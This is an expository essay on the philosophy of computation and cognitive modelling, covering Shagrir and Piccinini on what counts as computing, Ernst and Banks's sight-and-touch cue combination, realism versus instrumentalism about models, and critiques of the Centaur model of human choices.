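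Shagrir thinks the missing condition is representation. On his account, a system computes if its inputs and outputs represent things and two further conditions hold. The relation between the inputs and outputs must have the same mathematical form as a relation between the things they represent, and the physical process must carry out an abstract procedure with that same form.

His main example is a group of cells in the brainstem that helps control the eyes. They receive signals that represent how fast the eye is moving and produce signals that represent its position. Getting position from speed requires keeping a running total, which mathematicians call integration. If an eye turns at 20 degrees per second for a tenth of a second and then at 10 degrees per second for another tenth, it has turned 2 + 1 = 3 degrees. Integration relates the eye's speed to its position, and it is also the operation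 that turns the cells' inputs into their outputs.

Shagrir argues that a system's causes and structure alone often don't settle what it computes. Imagine a device with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low, medium or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only "high" as on, the output is on only when both inputs are on, so the device computes AND. If we count "medium" as on too, the output is on whenever at least one input is on, so it computes OR. Shagrir concludes that we have to know what the states represent to say which function the device computes.

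Piccinini would look instead at what the output does in the larger system, for example whether a medium output makes an arm move. Shagrir answers with a case where the two approaches give different answers. A medium output does not move the arm, but medium and high outputs both stand for oranges and a low output stands for apples. Scientists would use OR to explain how the device sorts fruit, even though AND fits the arm's movements.

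That is a good argument about how to explain the sorting, but it does not show that the device isn't also computing AND. *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?* compares the question with counting a pack of cards, where the right number is one or 52 depending on whether we choose to count packs or cards. On this view, we should ask which of the computational descriptions that fit the device's behaviour is most useful to science.

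The requirement of representation also has a drawback. Piccinini (2009), in *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, objects that computer scientists and mathematicians do not seem to assume that computation involves representation. For instance, an AND gate inside a chip computes but does not seem to refer to anything.

### Five hard cases

Neither account counts a planet in its orbit as a computer, because it has no parts whose job is to process anything and its positions do not represent anything. Both accounts do count the machine that Lord Kelvin had built in 1873 to predict the tides. It calculated the height of the tide, which the sea does not do, by adding up ten components. The motion of its toothed wheels stood for the effects of the Sun, the Moon and other influences.

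The stomach is a harder case for Piccinini than the planet because it has functions. It still fails his test because it depends on particular substances. Acid and enzymes have to break down food, and a device that processed patterns of voltage instead would provide no nutrients. Shagrir excludes the stomach because its states do not represent anything.

A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. Each number's distance along the scale is proportional to its logarithm, so on a scale 10 units long, 2 is at about 3.01 and 3 is at about 4.77. These add up to 7.78, the position of 6. Lengths are continuous quantities, not strings of digits, so a slide rule does not meet Piccinini's 2007 definition. He treats such devices as a separate kind of computer and gives a separate account of them. Shagrir can count the slide rule as a computer directly, because its lengths represent numbers and combine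 in the same pattern as the numbers do when multiplied.

A neuron either fires or does not, which led McCulloch and Pitts to compare neurons to digital switches. But the timing of a neuron's firing can vary continuously, and Piccinini and the neuroscientist Sonya Bahar have argued that the brain's computation is neither wholly digital nor wholly analog. Neurons also do much that isn't computing, such as taking in nutrients. On Piccinini's account, a neuron computes if its function is to turn patterns of incoming signals into outgoing ones by a rule. For Shagrir, the signals must also represent something, as signals from the cells that control the eyes do.

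Marr's theory of early vision describes how the visual system finds edges. Suppose the brightness at six neighbouring points is 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. For each of the four middle points, adding the brightness of its two neighbours and subtracting twice its own gives 0, 40, −40 and 0. The change from positive to negative marks the edge. In Marr's theory, cells in the retina and the brain do something like this to a slightly blurred image. On both accounts, this is computing if the theory is right, because the cells' function is to process signals, and the changes in their signals match changes in the light from the scene.

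Searle asks of Marr's theory, "Who is reading the description?" He suspects that it needs a little person in the head to interpret the results. But no reader is needed if other cells can use the results, for example to guide a hand. Searle also cites a classic study of the frog's eye, which he thinks explained the frog's vision through anatomy and physiology alone. He argues that such an explanation makes the computational level irrelevant. Yet the passage he quotes describes a nerve fibre that responds to the edge of an object whatever the edge's shape, so it already covers what the fibre detects as well as its chemistry and electricity.

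### What would show that a mind computes

Evidence that a mind computes must concern what goes on inside it, not only how well a model predicts its behaviour. Piccinini argues that the most important evidence will come from neuroscience, though psychology and AI matter too.

Research on eye movements provides an example of such evidence. Scientists knew that some cells represented the eye's speed and others its position, and inferred that something between them must integrate speed to get position. Shagrir points out that this inference assumes the brain's operation has the same form as the relation between speed and position. Researchers can also test the idea that the brain keeps a running total. People can hold their eyes still for many seconds in complete darkness, which requires some record of where the eyes are. Damage to the cells that keep this record makes the eyes drift back to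 a resting position, as we would expect if the system had lost its running total but could still start a movement.

Several kinds of finding would support a similar claim about thought. Researchers would have to identify brain states that correspond to the steps of a proposed procedure, without choosing the labels afterwards to make them fit. Changing one of those states would have to change the later ones as the procedure requires, including in situations beyond those used to build the model. The effects would also have to depend on the pattern of the signals and not on what produces them. Cochlear implants offer some evidence of this kind. They bypass damaged cells in the ear and stimulate the auditory nerve with electrical pulses, and many people who have them can follow speech.

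Classical CTM needs more than this, because the states must also have parts that recur in different roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene found a hint of such structure in *An Architecture for Encoding Sentence Meaning in Left Mid-Superior Temporal Cortex* (2015). They scanned people reading sentences such as "the truck hit the ball", and separate patches of the brain carried information about who did something and to whom. But these scans show only that brain patterns correlate with meanings, and the participants were reading sentences, not reasoning from them.

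Nobody has this kind of evidence for the inference from a wet kitchen floor to the neighbour's plumber. Researchers would have to find a state that represents the plumber, occurs in other thoughts about him, and changes the conclusion about the floor when they alter that state.

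## How a model can be useful if the mind is not a computer

Psychologists who build computational models need not believe the computational theory of mind (CTM). Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, argues that CTM fails but denies that research in cognitive science depends on it. Samuels, who has defended the classical theory against the relevance problem, agrees. CTM is a general claim about what minds are, whereas a classical model describes a particular process, such as doing a sum or planning a journey, as the manipulation of symbols. That description could be useful even if CTM is false.

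### Three ways to do without the theory

Samuels gives three ways this could happen. One is that the mind is a hybrid, in which some systems work as the classical theory describes and others do not. In 1996 the psychologist Steven Sloman proposed that people reason with two systems, one that follows rules and one that responds to similarity. The second system groups whales with fish because they look alike, while the first applies the rule that animals that suckle their young are mammals. A classical model could then be true of the first system but not the second.

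The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues have developed the program ACT-R since the 1980s to simulate many kinds of thinking. It combines symbols with quantities. It contains if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to add 3 and 4, look in memory for their sum". Each stored fact has a number that rises with use and falls with time, and whether the program finds the sum, and how fast, depends on that number. If the number is too low, as it might be in a simulation of a young child, the program can use another rule and count instead.

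Fodor's view of the mind was a hybrid in this sense. On his view, a classical model of how people work out the grammar of a sentence could therefore be literally true, even though CTM is false as an account of the whole mind.

A model can also explain something at one level of detail even if the theory behind it is wrong about what the thing is. Samuels compares this with the use of electrical circuit theory to explain neurons, which nobody takes to show that neurons are electrical circuits. A neuron's outer membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, and lets some of it leak away, as a resistor does. Multiplying the resistance by the capacitance gives the time the voltage takes to cover about 63 per cent of the distance to a new level. With a resistance of 100 million ohms and a capacitance of 100 trillionths of a farad, that time is 10 milliseconds. This explains why signals that arrive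 a few milliseconds apart add together.

Circuit theory works for neurons because their membranes have resistance and capacitance. For a classical model to explain thinking in the same way, something in the mind would have to change roughly as the model's symbols change. A modeller who wants this kind of explanation can deny that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, but must still accept that the model's steps correspond to something in the mind.

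A model can also show how something is possible. The Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, found proofs for 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It used rules of thumb to avoid trying every possible series of steps. Its success showed that a machine could discover proofs this way, though it didn't prove that logicians think this way.

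Demonstrations of this kind are most useful against claims that something is impossible, as the small string-matching program was against Fodor's argument about the trip to Chicago. But a demonstration shows only what the program can do, and that program did not have to find the relevant sentences itself.

### What a program makes its author decide

Suppose a psychologist says you thought of the neighbour's plumber because your mind filtered out the irrelevant beliefs. A filter that can recognise irrelevant beliefs already has the ability that needed explaining, so it is a homunculus, a little thinker inside the head. Samuels says that classical models "leave nowhere for homunculi to hide". A psychologist who tries to write the filter as a program soon discovers the gap in the explanation, because the computer can't filter anything until someone has specified which beliefs to discard and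 how to recognise them.

He is right about the program, but the programmer can act as the homunculus, as Thagard did when he set up ECHO. Judging such a model therefore requires looking at what the modeller supplied as well as what the program did.

Writing explanations as working programs also meets an old objection from the behaviourists, who wanted psychology to do without inner states. They said it is too easy to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, because someone can always invent some to fit what a person has done. Zenon Pylyshyn, Fodor's ally against connectionism, replied that this problem disappears once an explanation has to be a detailed procedure, because then people usually can't find even one that works.

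Exact assumptions also lead to predictions that a looser theory would not make. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum's 2007 work on how children learn words is a good example. A teacher points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep", which might mean Dalmatian or dog. Suppose the child knows of 5 Dalmatians among 50 dogs, and the teacher picked the example at random from the things the word covers. The chance of picking that particular animal is then 1 in 5 if "fep" means Dalmatian and 1 in 50 if it means dog. One example therefore favours "Dalmatian" by 10 to 1, and three Dalmatians in a row favour it by 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 to 1.

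Children may also expect new words to name familiar kinds such as dogs. If that expectation initially favours "dog" by 20 to 1, "dog" is still ahead by 2 to 1 after one Dalmatian, but "Dalmatian" is ahead by 50 to 1 after three. Xu and Tenenbaum found that both children and adults narrowed the meaning of a word in this way. The calculation assumes that someone who knows the word chose the examples. If the learners choose them, three Dalmatians are much weaker evidence of what the word means, and in a further experiment such learners narrowed the word less. The claim that children learn from examples would not, by itself, have suggested that experiment.

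These models are called Bayesian because they use the rules of probability to work out how far evidence should change a belief. Samuels notes that Bayesian modellers are not generally committed to CTM, even though some of their models use structured symbols much as classical ones do. He makes a similar point about Take the Best, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein's rule. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person following the rule considers the most reliable clue first and stops at the first clue that favours one city.

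Suppose the clues, in order, are having a leading football team, a university and an airport. If one city has only the team and the other has only the university and the airport, the rule picks the first city, while a person who counted clues would pick the second. Researchers can therefore test whether people follow the rule, whatever they think about the mind. The judgement is also a belief about the world, the sort of thing Fodor thought computational psychology could not explain.

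### Mathematics and links between sciences

Horst argues that even if computers have not given psychology an account of what the mind is, they offer it exact mathematical descriptions and connections with neighbouring sciences, both of which mature sciences tend to have.

A science can describe a pattern precisely without explaining it. Newton's equations described how bodies attract one another but did not explain why they do. Descartes's rival physics offered a mechanism for gravity, in which particles push on one another, but Newton's theory replaced it. In chemistry, Edward Frankland introduced the idea of valence, the number of bonds an element can form, in 1852, and Dmitri Mendeleev produced his periodic table in 1869. Physicists explained these patterns only in the twentieth century, when they understood how electrons are arranged in atoms.

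Psychologists have had exact laws for some aspects of perception, but few for thinking. Horst suggests that computer science could supply the mathematics, because it has a precise language for describing how each state of a system depends on the others. It also guarantees that a physical object could be organised as described, at least if the description is finite. But the description doesn't specify what the system is made of, so it could fit silicon chips, gears, a set of galaxies or even an immaterial soul.

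One of Horst's examples is thoughts about thoughts, such as wishing that I believed my neighbour was trustworthy, or remembering having once believed in Atlantis. A formal description would need a rule that lets one thought contain another, which can itself contain another. Memory needs two kinds of rule. A rule about which thoughts can occur must allow people to seem to remember seeing something they never saw, and a separate rule must say that such a memory is correct only when the person did see the thing. Writing a program forces a person to separate these rules, which are easy to confuse when describing memory informally.

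An exact description can help connect psychology with neuroscience. Horst compares it to a hastily drawn map that shows researchers what to look for in the brain. Research on the cells that control the eyes proceeded this way.

Horst leaves open whether the computer will turn out to be the right source of mathematics for describing the mind. He allows that something like the frame problem might show that thinking has a form no digital machine could have, in which case psychologists would need a different kind of theory. Fodor drew much the same conclusion from abduction. On Horst's approach, classical models, neural networks and information theory should be judged against each other by how exactly, simply and naturally they describe the mind, not by whether they solve a philosophical problem.

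Newton's example shows that a science can prosper while its deepest question is unanswered, but not that psychology's models deserve similar trust. Newton covered the planets, the tides and falling stones with a few equations, while most psychological models cover one task. Horst accepts that his case describes only what computational psychology would achieve if it succeeded.

### Does psychology need vindication?

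Many philosophers valued CTM because it seemed to vindicate explanations by belief and desire, which they worried had no place in a physical world. Fodor wrote in 1987, in a sentence that Horst quotes, "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." He meant that a belief can be about whales only because of further facts that do not themselves involve meaning. If there are no such facts, then on this view we might have to conclude that beliefs do not exist, as chemists did with phlogiston, a substance they once used to explain burning.

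Horst thinks that when a successful science conflicts with a philosophical theory of what science should be like, the theory should give way. Many of Newton's contemporaries thought it absurd that a body could act at a distance, but the evidence for gravity was so strong that they had to change their idea of causes. Psychologists take it for granted that people have experiences and beliefs. Someone who studies how people see a red square does not first prove that they see one.

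Horst also rejects the idea that something is real only if it appears in a scientific law. There are probably no laws of nature about Toyotas, but he does not doubt that his car is real. Beliefs could similarly be real even if nobody ever discovers strict laws about them, and Horst doubts that there are any such laws.

A defender of vindication can reply that cars are a poor comparison, because it is puzzling how anything physical could be about whales but not how a Toyota could be a physical object. Horst accepts that philosophers still have to answer this question and denies only that psychologists must wait for the answer. His argument on this point is persuasive, because a study of memory or word learning would look the same whichever answer was right. The comparison with gravity is less convincing, because Newton's critics gave way only when faced with a theory that predicted so much,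 and no theory of belief has a comparable record.

One of the main attractions of CTM is that it showed how a physical process could also be reasoning. If Horst is right, this matters much less to psychology, because scientists can do without that proof and still have their models.

### Combining sight and touch

An example from perception shows how much a model can do without assuming CTM. Suppose you look at a small block while holding it between finger and thumb. Sight and touch each give you a slightly unreliable estimate of its height. If you judged the height many times with either sense alone, your judgements would scatter around the true value. Suppose the standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter, is 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch.

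On one occasion the block looks 50 mm tall and feels 55 mm tall. If you give sight a weight of *w* and touch the rest, your combined estimate is 50*w* + 55(1 − *w*). The best weight is the one that makes the combined judgements scatter least. If each sense is right on average and their errors are unrelated, the variance of the combined estimate, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

*w*² × 1² + (1 − *w*)² × 2² = 5(*w* − 0.8)² + 0.8.

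The squared term cannot be negative, so the variance is smallest when *w* is 0.8. The minimum variance is also 0.8, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.89 mm.

| Weight on sight | Weight on touch | Combined estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 55 mm | 2.00 mm |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.5 mm | 1.12 mm |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 51 mm | 0.89 mm |
| 1 | 0 | 50 mm | 1.00 mm |

The best weighted average of sight and touch is more precise than sight alone, even though touch is much less precise than sight. A plain average is less precise than sight alone because it gives touch too much weight. In general, if the standard deviations are *s* for sight and *t* for touch, the best weight for sight is *t*² / (*s*² + *t*²).

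In an experiment published in 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people combine the senses in this way. Four people judged the height of a raised bar, about 55 mm tall on average. They saw a three-dimensional image of the bar in a mirror that hid their hand, while two small robotic devices pushed back against their finger and thumb as a real bar would. Ernst and Banks could therefore make the bar look one height and feel another, and could make sight less reliable by scattering the dots that formed the image.

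They first tested each sense separately by asking which of two bars was taller. From touch alone, people needed a difference of about 4.7 mm to choose correctly 84 per cent of the time. From sight alone, they needed about 2.2 mm with the clearest image and about 11 mm with the noisiest. These differences are proportional to the standard deviations, so they can be used directly in the formula, which gives sight a weight of about 0.82 with the clearest image and about 0.15 with the noisiest.

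People then saw and felt the bar at the same time, for one second. On some trials the seen and felt heights differed by 3 or 6 mm, though nobody noticed. To find the weight a person gave to sight, Ernst and Banks looked for the ordinary bar that seemed equally tall. For example, if a bar that looked 58 mm and felt 52 mm seemed as tall as an ordinary 57 mm bar, sight had a weight of five sixths.

The weights were close to those the model predicted. People relied mostly on sight when the image was clear and mostly on touch when it was very noisy. They also told heights apart better with both senses than with either alone, by about as much as the model predicted. Because the noise changed unpredictably from trial to trial, they must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each bar was present.

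### Later tests

Other experiments on judging size by sight and touch agree with this result. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* (2014) reports that people also adjust the weights when a tool changes how precisely their hand can sense size.

Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, studied touch alone. Their 34 participants held unseen disks by the edge between thumb and index finger and judged which of two was larger. The distance between the fingers is one clue to a disk's size. The dents its edge makes in the skin of the finger and thumb are two more, since a smaller disk curves more sharply. Allen and Goldreich compared the best weighted average of the three clues with two simpler strategies, using only the most reliable clue and taking a plain average.

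Before interpreting their results, the researchers ran the experiment on thousands of simulated participants whose strategy they knew. Of 1,000 simulated participants who used only the best clue, the method wrongly classified 516 as using the weighted average when the disks were round. That number fell to 157 when the disks were not quite round, so that the distance between the fingers suggested one size and the dents another.

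The method classified 8 of 12 real participants as using the weighted average in the first experiment and 8 of 11 in the second, both with round disks. In the third experiment, which included the misshapen disks, it did so for 10 of 11 with far greater confidence. The last result deserves the most weight. The simulations also show how modelling can help an experimenter, since they identified which experiment could distinguish the three strategies.

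The model predicts less accurately how people combine sight and hearing. In *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, a preregistered replication, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) had 36 people judge where sounds and sights came from. Combining the senses reduced the scatter of people's judgements as predicted, but people gave sight more weight than the model predicts. In *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination*, Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2019) tested judgements of rate as well as location, and found a smaller benefit from combining the senses than the model predicts.

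Such a mismatch may mean that people combine the senses imperfectly, or that the model makes a false assumption about the senses. The usual calculation assumes that errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* shows that when errors follow another pattern, even someone who makes the best possible use of the clues can depart from the calculation's prediction. People also have reason not to combine signals that come from different things. In *Amputees but not healthy subjects optimally integrate non-spatially matched visuo-tactile stimuli*, healthy people did not combine sight and touch optimally when the signals came from different places.

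The model is still useful despite these failures. Without the formula, which specifies how heavily people should rely on sight, Meijer and colleagues could not have found that people rely on it too heavily.

### What the modeller has to believe

Someone who accepts the sight-and-touch model must believe that people's judgements fall between what they see and what they feel, that the more reliable sense has more influence, and that something in the nervous system makes judgements depend on reliability. They need not believe that the brain contains symbols for the numbers 0.8 and 0.2 or multiplies by them.

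A mechanical device can reach the same answer. In one such device, a spring connects the 50 mm mark on a ruler to a pointer, and a second spring, a quarter as stiff, connects the 55 mm mark to the same pointer. If the springs have no length when slack, the pointer comes to rest at 51 mm, where the two pulls balance. The formula describes this position exactly, but no part of the device calculates it.

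Ernst and Banks suggested how nerve cells might do something similar. Suppose each cell responds most strongly to one height and less strongly to nearby heights. When the block looks 50 mm tall and feels 55 mm tall, activity among the sight cells peaks at 50, and activity among the touch cells forms a broader peak at 55. Suppose a third group of cells responds to the product of the two. If the sight and touch peaks have standard deviations of 1 and 2 mm, and each has a maximum of 1, the product is about 0.044 at 50 mm, 0.082 at 51 mm and 0.044 at 52 mm, so the combined peak is at 51. If the image becomes blurred, the sight peak spreads out and the combined peak moves towards touch, although no cell has calculated how reliable either sense is.

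Other researchers make the stronger claim that nerve cells represent probabilities and combine them by the rules of probability theory. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, distinguish models that describe only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs from models that also make claims about the mechanism in between. The height judgements support a model of the first kind, but they do not show which mechanism produces them. It is a further question whether a model that omits the mechanism explains the judgements or only predicts them.

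Fodor did not object to this kind of work, since his advice to do nothing for the time being applied to abduction, not perception. His 1983 book held that computational psychology had a real chance of explaining the modular part of the mind, and Wilson recalls that it encouraged a great deal of research on modules, including work on how children understand physical objects and other people's minds.

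## Whether such models explain or only predict

Some philosophers think the formula for combining sight and touch explains people's judgements of height even though it leaves out the mechanism. Others think it only predicts them, and that an explanation requires a claim about what goes on inside the head. If the second group is right, psychologists can stay neutral about the computational theory of mind (CTM) when they predict behaviour, but perhaps not when they explain it.

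### The argument from success

A realist about models holds that a successful model is probably a roughly true account of what it models. If a program keeps predicting what people will do, this would be a strange coincidence unless their minds did something like what the program does. On this view, a psychologist who relies on computational models but won't say whether the mind computes is refusing to draw the obvious conclusion.

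Fodor's "only game in town" argument in *The Language of Thought* is of this kind. He found no workable rival to the theory that thinking is computation over mental symbols, and he argued that since "remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all", psychologists were provisionally committed to such symbols.

If a theory is the best one available, that is a good reason to work with it but a weaker reason to believe it. A doctor may give a patient the only available drug while doubting that it will work. In 2000, Fodor still thought the computational theory of mind (CTM) was the best available theory of cognition, but he also thought it was false of much of cognition.

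A model can make successful predictions without describing the mechanism that produces what it predicts. For about fourteen centuries, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with Ptolemy's system, in which each planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels around a larger one. The system worked because circles on circles can approximate almost any regularly repeating path, including a planet's apparent path as seen from a moving Earth. A model's success is therefore evidence for the mechanism it describes only if a model with the wrong mechanism would probably have failed.

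### An equation for two fingers

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), David Kaplan and Carl Craver argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism responsible for it, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

One of their main examples has nothing to do with computation. Rest your hands on a table and wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As you speed up, your fingers will suddenly switch to mirror-image movement, both inwards and then both outwards. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this in 1985 with a single equation. If φ is the lag between the fingers, with 0° for mirror-image movement and 180° for parallel movement, then

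dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ,

where *a* and *b* are positive and *b* becomes smaller relative to *a* as the fingers speed up. Suppose a small disturbance *x* pushes the fingers away from parallel movement. According to the equation, *x* then changes at the rate (*a* − 4*b*)*x*. While *b* is more than a quarter of *a*, this is negative and the disturbance dies away. Once *b* falls below a quarter of *a*, the disturbance grows and the fingers leave the parallel pattern. Near mirror-image movement the rate is −(*a* + 4*b*)*x*, so disturbances always die away, and speeding up never causes a switch in the other direction.

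The equation also implies that people will recover more slowly from a nudge as they approach the switch, because *a* − 4*b* is then close to zero. Experimenters found that they do. Some philosophers conclude that the equation explains the switch. Kaplan and Craver deny this, because *a* and *b* do not stand for anything in the muscles or nerves. They are right that the equation gives no reason why speed should lower *b* relative to *a*. But someone who understands the equation knows why the switch is sudden and goes only one way, which is more than a record of past finger movements would provide.

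### Explaining without the mechanism

Frances Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, sees more explanatory value in models that leave out the mechanism. She argues that computational psychologists typically explain an ability by identifying a familiar mathematical function that the system computes and showing how computing it contributes to the ability. They may also propose a procedure for computing the function, but the explanation does not require one.

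One of her examples is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's account of reaching. Suppose your hand is 20 cm to the right of your chest and 30 cm in front of it, and a cup is 5 cm to the right and 50 cm in front. Subtracting the hand's position from the cup's gives −15 and 20, so the hand must move 15 cm to the left and 20 cm forward. On this account, people reach cups successfully because their brains compute that difference.

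The account also predicts mistakes. If a prism makes your hand appear 5 cm too far to the right, subtraction gives a movement of 20 cm to the left, so your hand ends up 5 cm to the left of the cup. In 1995 Yves Rossetti and colleagues found errors in this direction, but smaller, as we would expect if people also rely on feeling where their hand is.

Egan thinks this way of working also answers Searle's and Putnam's claim that a wall or a rock runs programs. Psychologists start with a system that can do something, such as see edges, and ask how it does it, but a rock has no such ability to explain. Egan adds that people can use a calculator only if they can tell its states apart. Even if changes among a rock's smallest particles happened to match addition, nobody could detect them, so nobody could use the rock to add.

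Her view still commits modellers to a claim about the brain as well as about behaviour, because it requires the system to go into the right state for every input the function covers. This claim is much weaker than classical CTM, since a brain could subtract positions without containing any sentences. But it leaves out the procedure, which psychologists need if they want to explain why children take longer to add two numbers as the smaller one increases.

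The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta defends another kind of explanation without mechanisms. Her example is normalisation, a calculation in which a nerve cell's response depends on its own input divided by the total input to it and its neighbours. Suppose the response is 100 times the cell's input, divided by the total input plus 10. An input of 20 produces a response of about 67 when the neighbours are quiet, but only 25 when the total input is 70. Normalisation occurs in many animals and many parts of the brain, apparently through different circuits. Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that we can explain why it is so common by how efficiently it lets cells use their limited range of responses. Describing one circuit in detail would not explain why normalisation is so common.

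In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), Chirimuuta treats computation as a simplification that scientists need because the brain is too complicated to study in full. She compares it with the reflex, which an earlier generation of physiologists used as their basic unit. Charles Sherrington, the main developer of that approach, called the simple reflex "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction". If computation is also a convenient fiction, the success of computational models is not evidence that the brain is literally a computer. Chirimuuta's comparison shows how a science can advance by using an idealisation, but it does not show that computation is one. That depends on the evidence in each case, and there is good evidence that brain cells keep a running total of eye movements.

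### Assumptions about light

The same dispute has arisen over Bayesian models of perception. Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès argued in *Bayes in the Brain* (2012) that the success of models like the sight-and-touch formula does not show that the brain represents probabilities. They recommended an instrumentalist view, which treats the models as tools for predicting behaviour and organising data.

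In reply, Michael Rescorla defends realism, and his best evidence comes from an experiment on shading. A shaded disc looks like a bump if its upper part is brighter and like a dent if its lower part is, because people assume that light comes from above. A Bayesian model represents this assumption as a probability for each direction of light. In *Experience Can Change the "Light-from-Above" Prior* (2004), Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let people touch shaded objects whose felt shapes fitted a different direction of light. Afterwards, people judged shapes as though they assumed a new direction. They did the same when judging how light or dark surfaces were, a task they had not practised.

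For a realist, one inner state plays the role of the assumption about the light's direction in both tasks, so changing it changes both. An instrumentalist can put the new direction into both sets of equations, but had no reason to expect that the second set would need it. This is a better argument from success than Fodor's, because a rival mechanism with a separate habit for each task would have left the second unchanged. But the inner state could be a pattern of connections between cells rather than a sentence about light, so Rescorla's realism commits him to something like probabilities in the head, but not to classical CTM.

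### Centaur

Centaur is a more difficult case, since it predicts a great deal although its makers put no theory of thinking into it. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each person's session in English, one choice after another. They then took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and added new parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of that total. They trained only the new parameters, and only to predict people's responses.

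The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back and on experiments not in the training set. They compared it with the original Llama and with models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Each model's score depends on the probability it gave to what a person did. The table converts the average scores into typical probabilities (geometric means).

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
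|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A known game with a new story, about magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice among three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions from law school admission tests | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that compared them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that the comparison disadvantages the older models, because psychologists usually adjust them to each individual and here used one setting for everybody. Even so, the breadth of Centaur's success is new. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, which Allen Newell called for in 1990. But Binz agreed in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind.

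### What Centaur responds to

A model might predict people's choices without using information about the task they were doing. People tend to repeat themselves, for example, so their earlier choices are a good guide to the next one. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu report in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns, and that it can beat specialised models even when the text doesn't describe the task.

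In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested four of the tasks on which Centaur does best. In one, people learn which trees to plant in which garden, pressing J to reject a tree and another key to accept it. When Liu and Ding removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to choose J every time, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they kept only the list of past choices, it did so on two. Centaur did best with the full text, so it was using some of the text they had removed.

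The order to choose J is a weaker test of understanding than it seems. Liu and Ding reason that a model that understood the order would have obeyed it. But Centaur was trained to predict what the person in the text would do, and the text went on to show a person who was plainly not pressing J every time, so a good predictor would ignore the order. The results without instructions are harder to dismiss, though Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute noted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that they cover only four tasks. He still thought the critics had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science's questions.

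Oh and Gobet (2026) give a partial answer in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they got with generic wording, but kept the record of choices. The models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance, so they were using the content of the experiments as well as the habits of the participants. This is evidence about models of Centaur's type, but not about Centaur itself.

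Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion learned numbers can match one with 70 billion at predicting new participants in familiar experiments. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the 14 models beat the best model that had no training on human choices. A model's accuracy on familiar experiments is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

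### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

Namazova and colleagues distinguish between predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones and reproducing the person's behavior without that record. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines for 100 turns, and after turn 50 the better machine becomes the worse one. The player notices and changes machines on turn 56. A model that always predicts the same choice as last time will be wrong once in 99 predictions, but if it plays by itself, it will never change machines.

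They had Centaur play such a game, adding its own choices to the text instead of a person's. It adapted only weakly after the switch, and in some runs never did. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in that game and explored to a similar degree. Both findings could be correct, because Centaur could match people on average without responding to the number of turns left. The game's designers wanted to study that response.

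Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A Model without a Theory* (2025) that nothing in the model reflects the basic limits of human minds. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. According to O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (2025), Centaur recalled as many as 256 and could respond in a millisecond when told to.

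To explain behaviour, a theory has to rule some behaviour out. ACT-R, for example, assumes that unused memories fade, so it could not fit people whose memories grew stronger without use. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur could learn to fit such people as easily as people whose memories fade. They conclude that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism.

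In a second paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that Centaur is general at all. They argue that it has only one task, continuing a text about somebody in an experiment, so all 160 of its experiments are the same. This argument proves too much, because it would equally show that a person has only one task, turning signals from the senses into muscle movements. Centaur's generality is better judged by its performance on unfamiliar experiments, which has been mixed.

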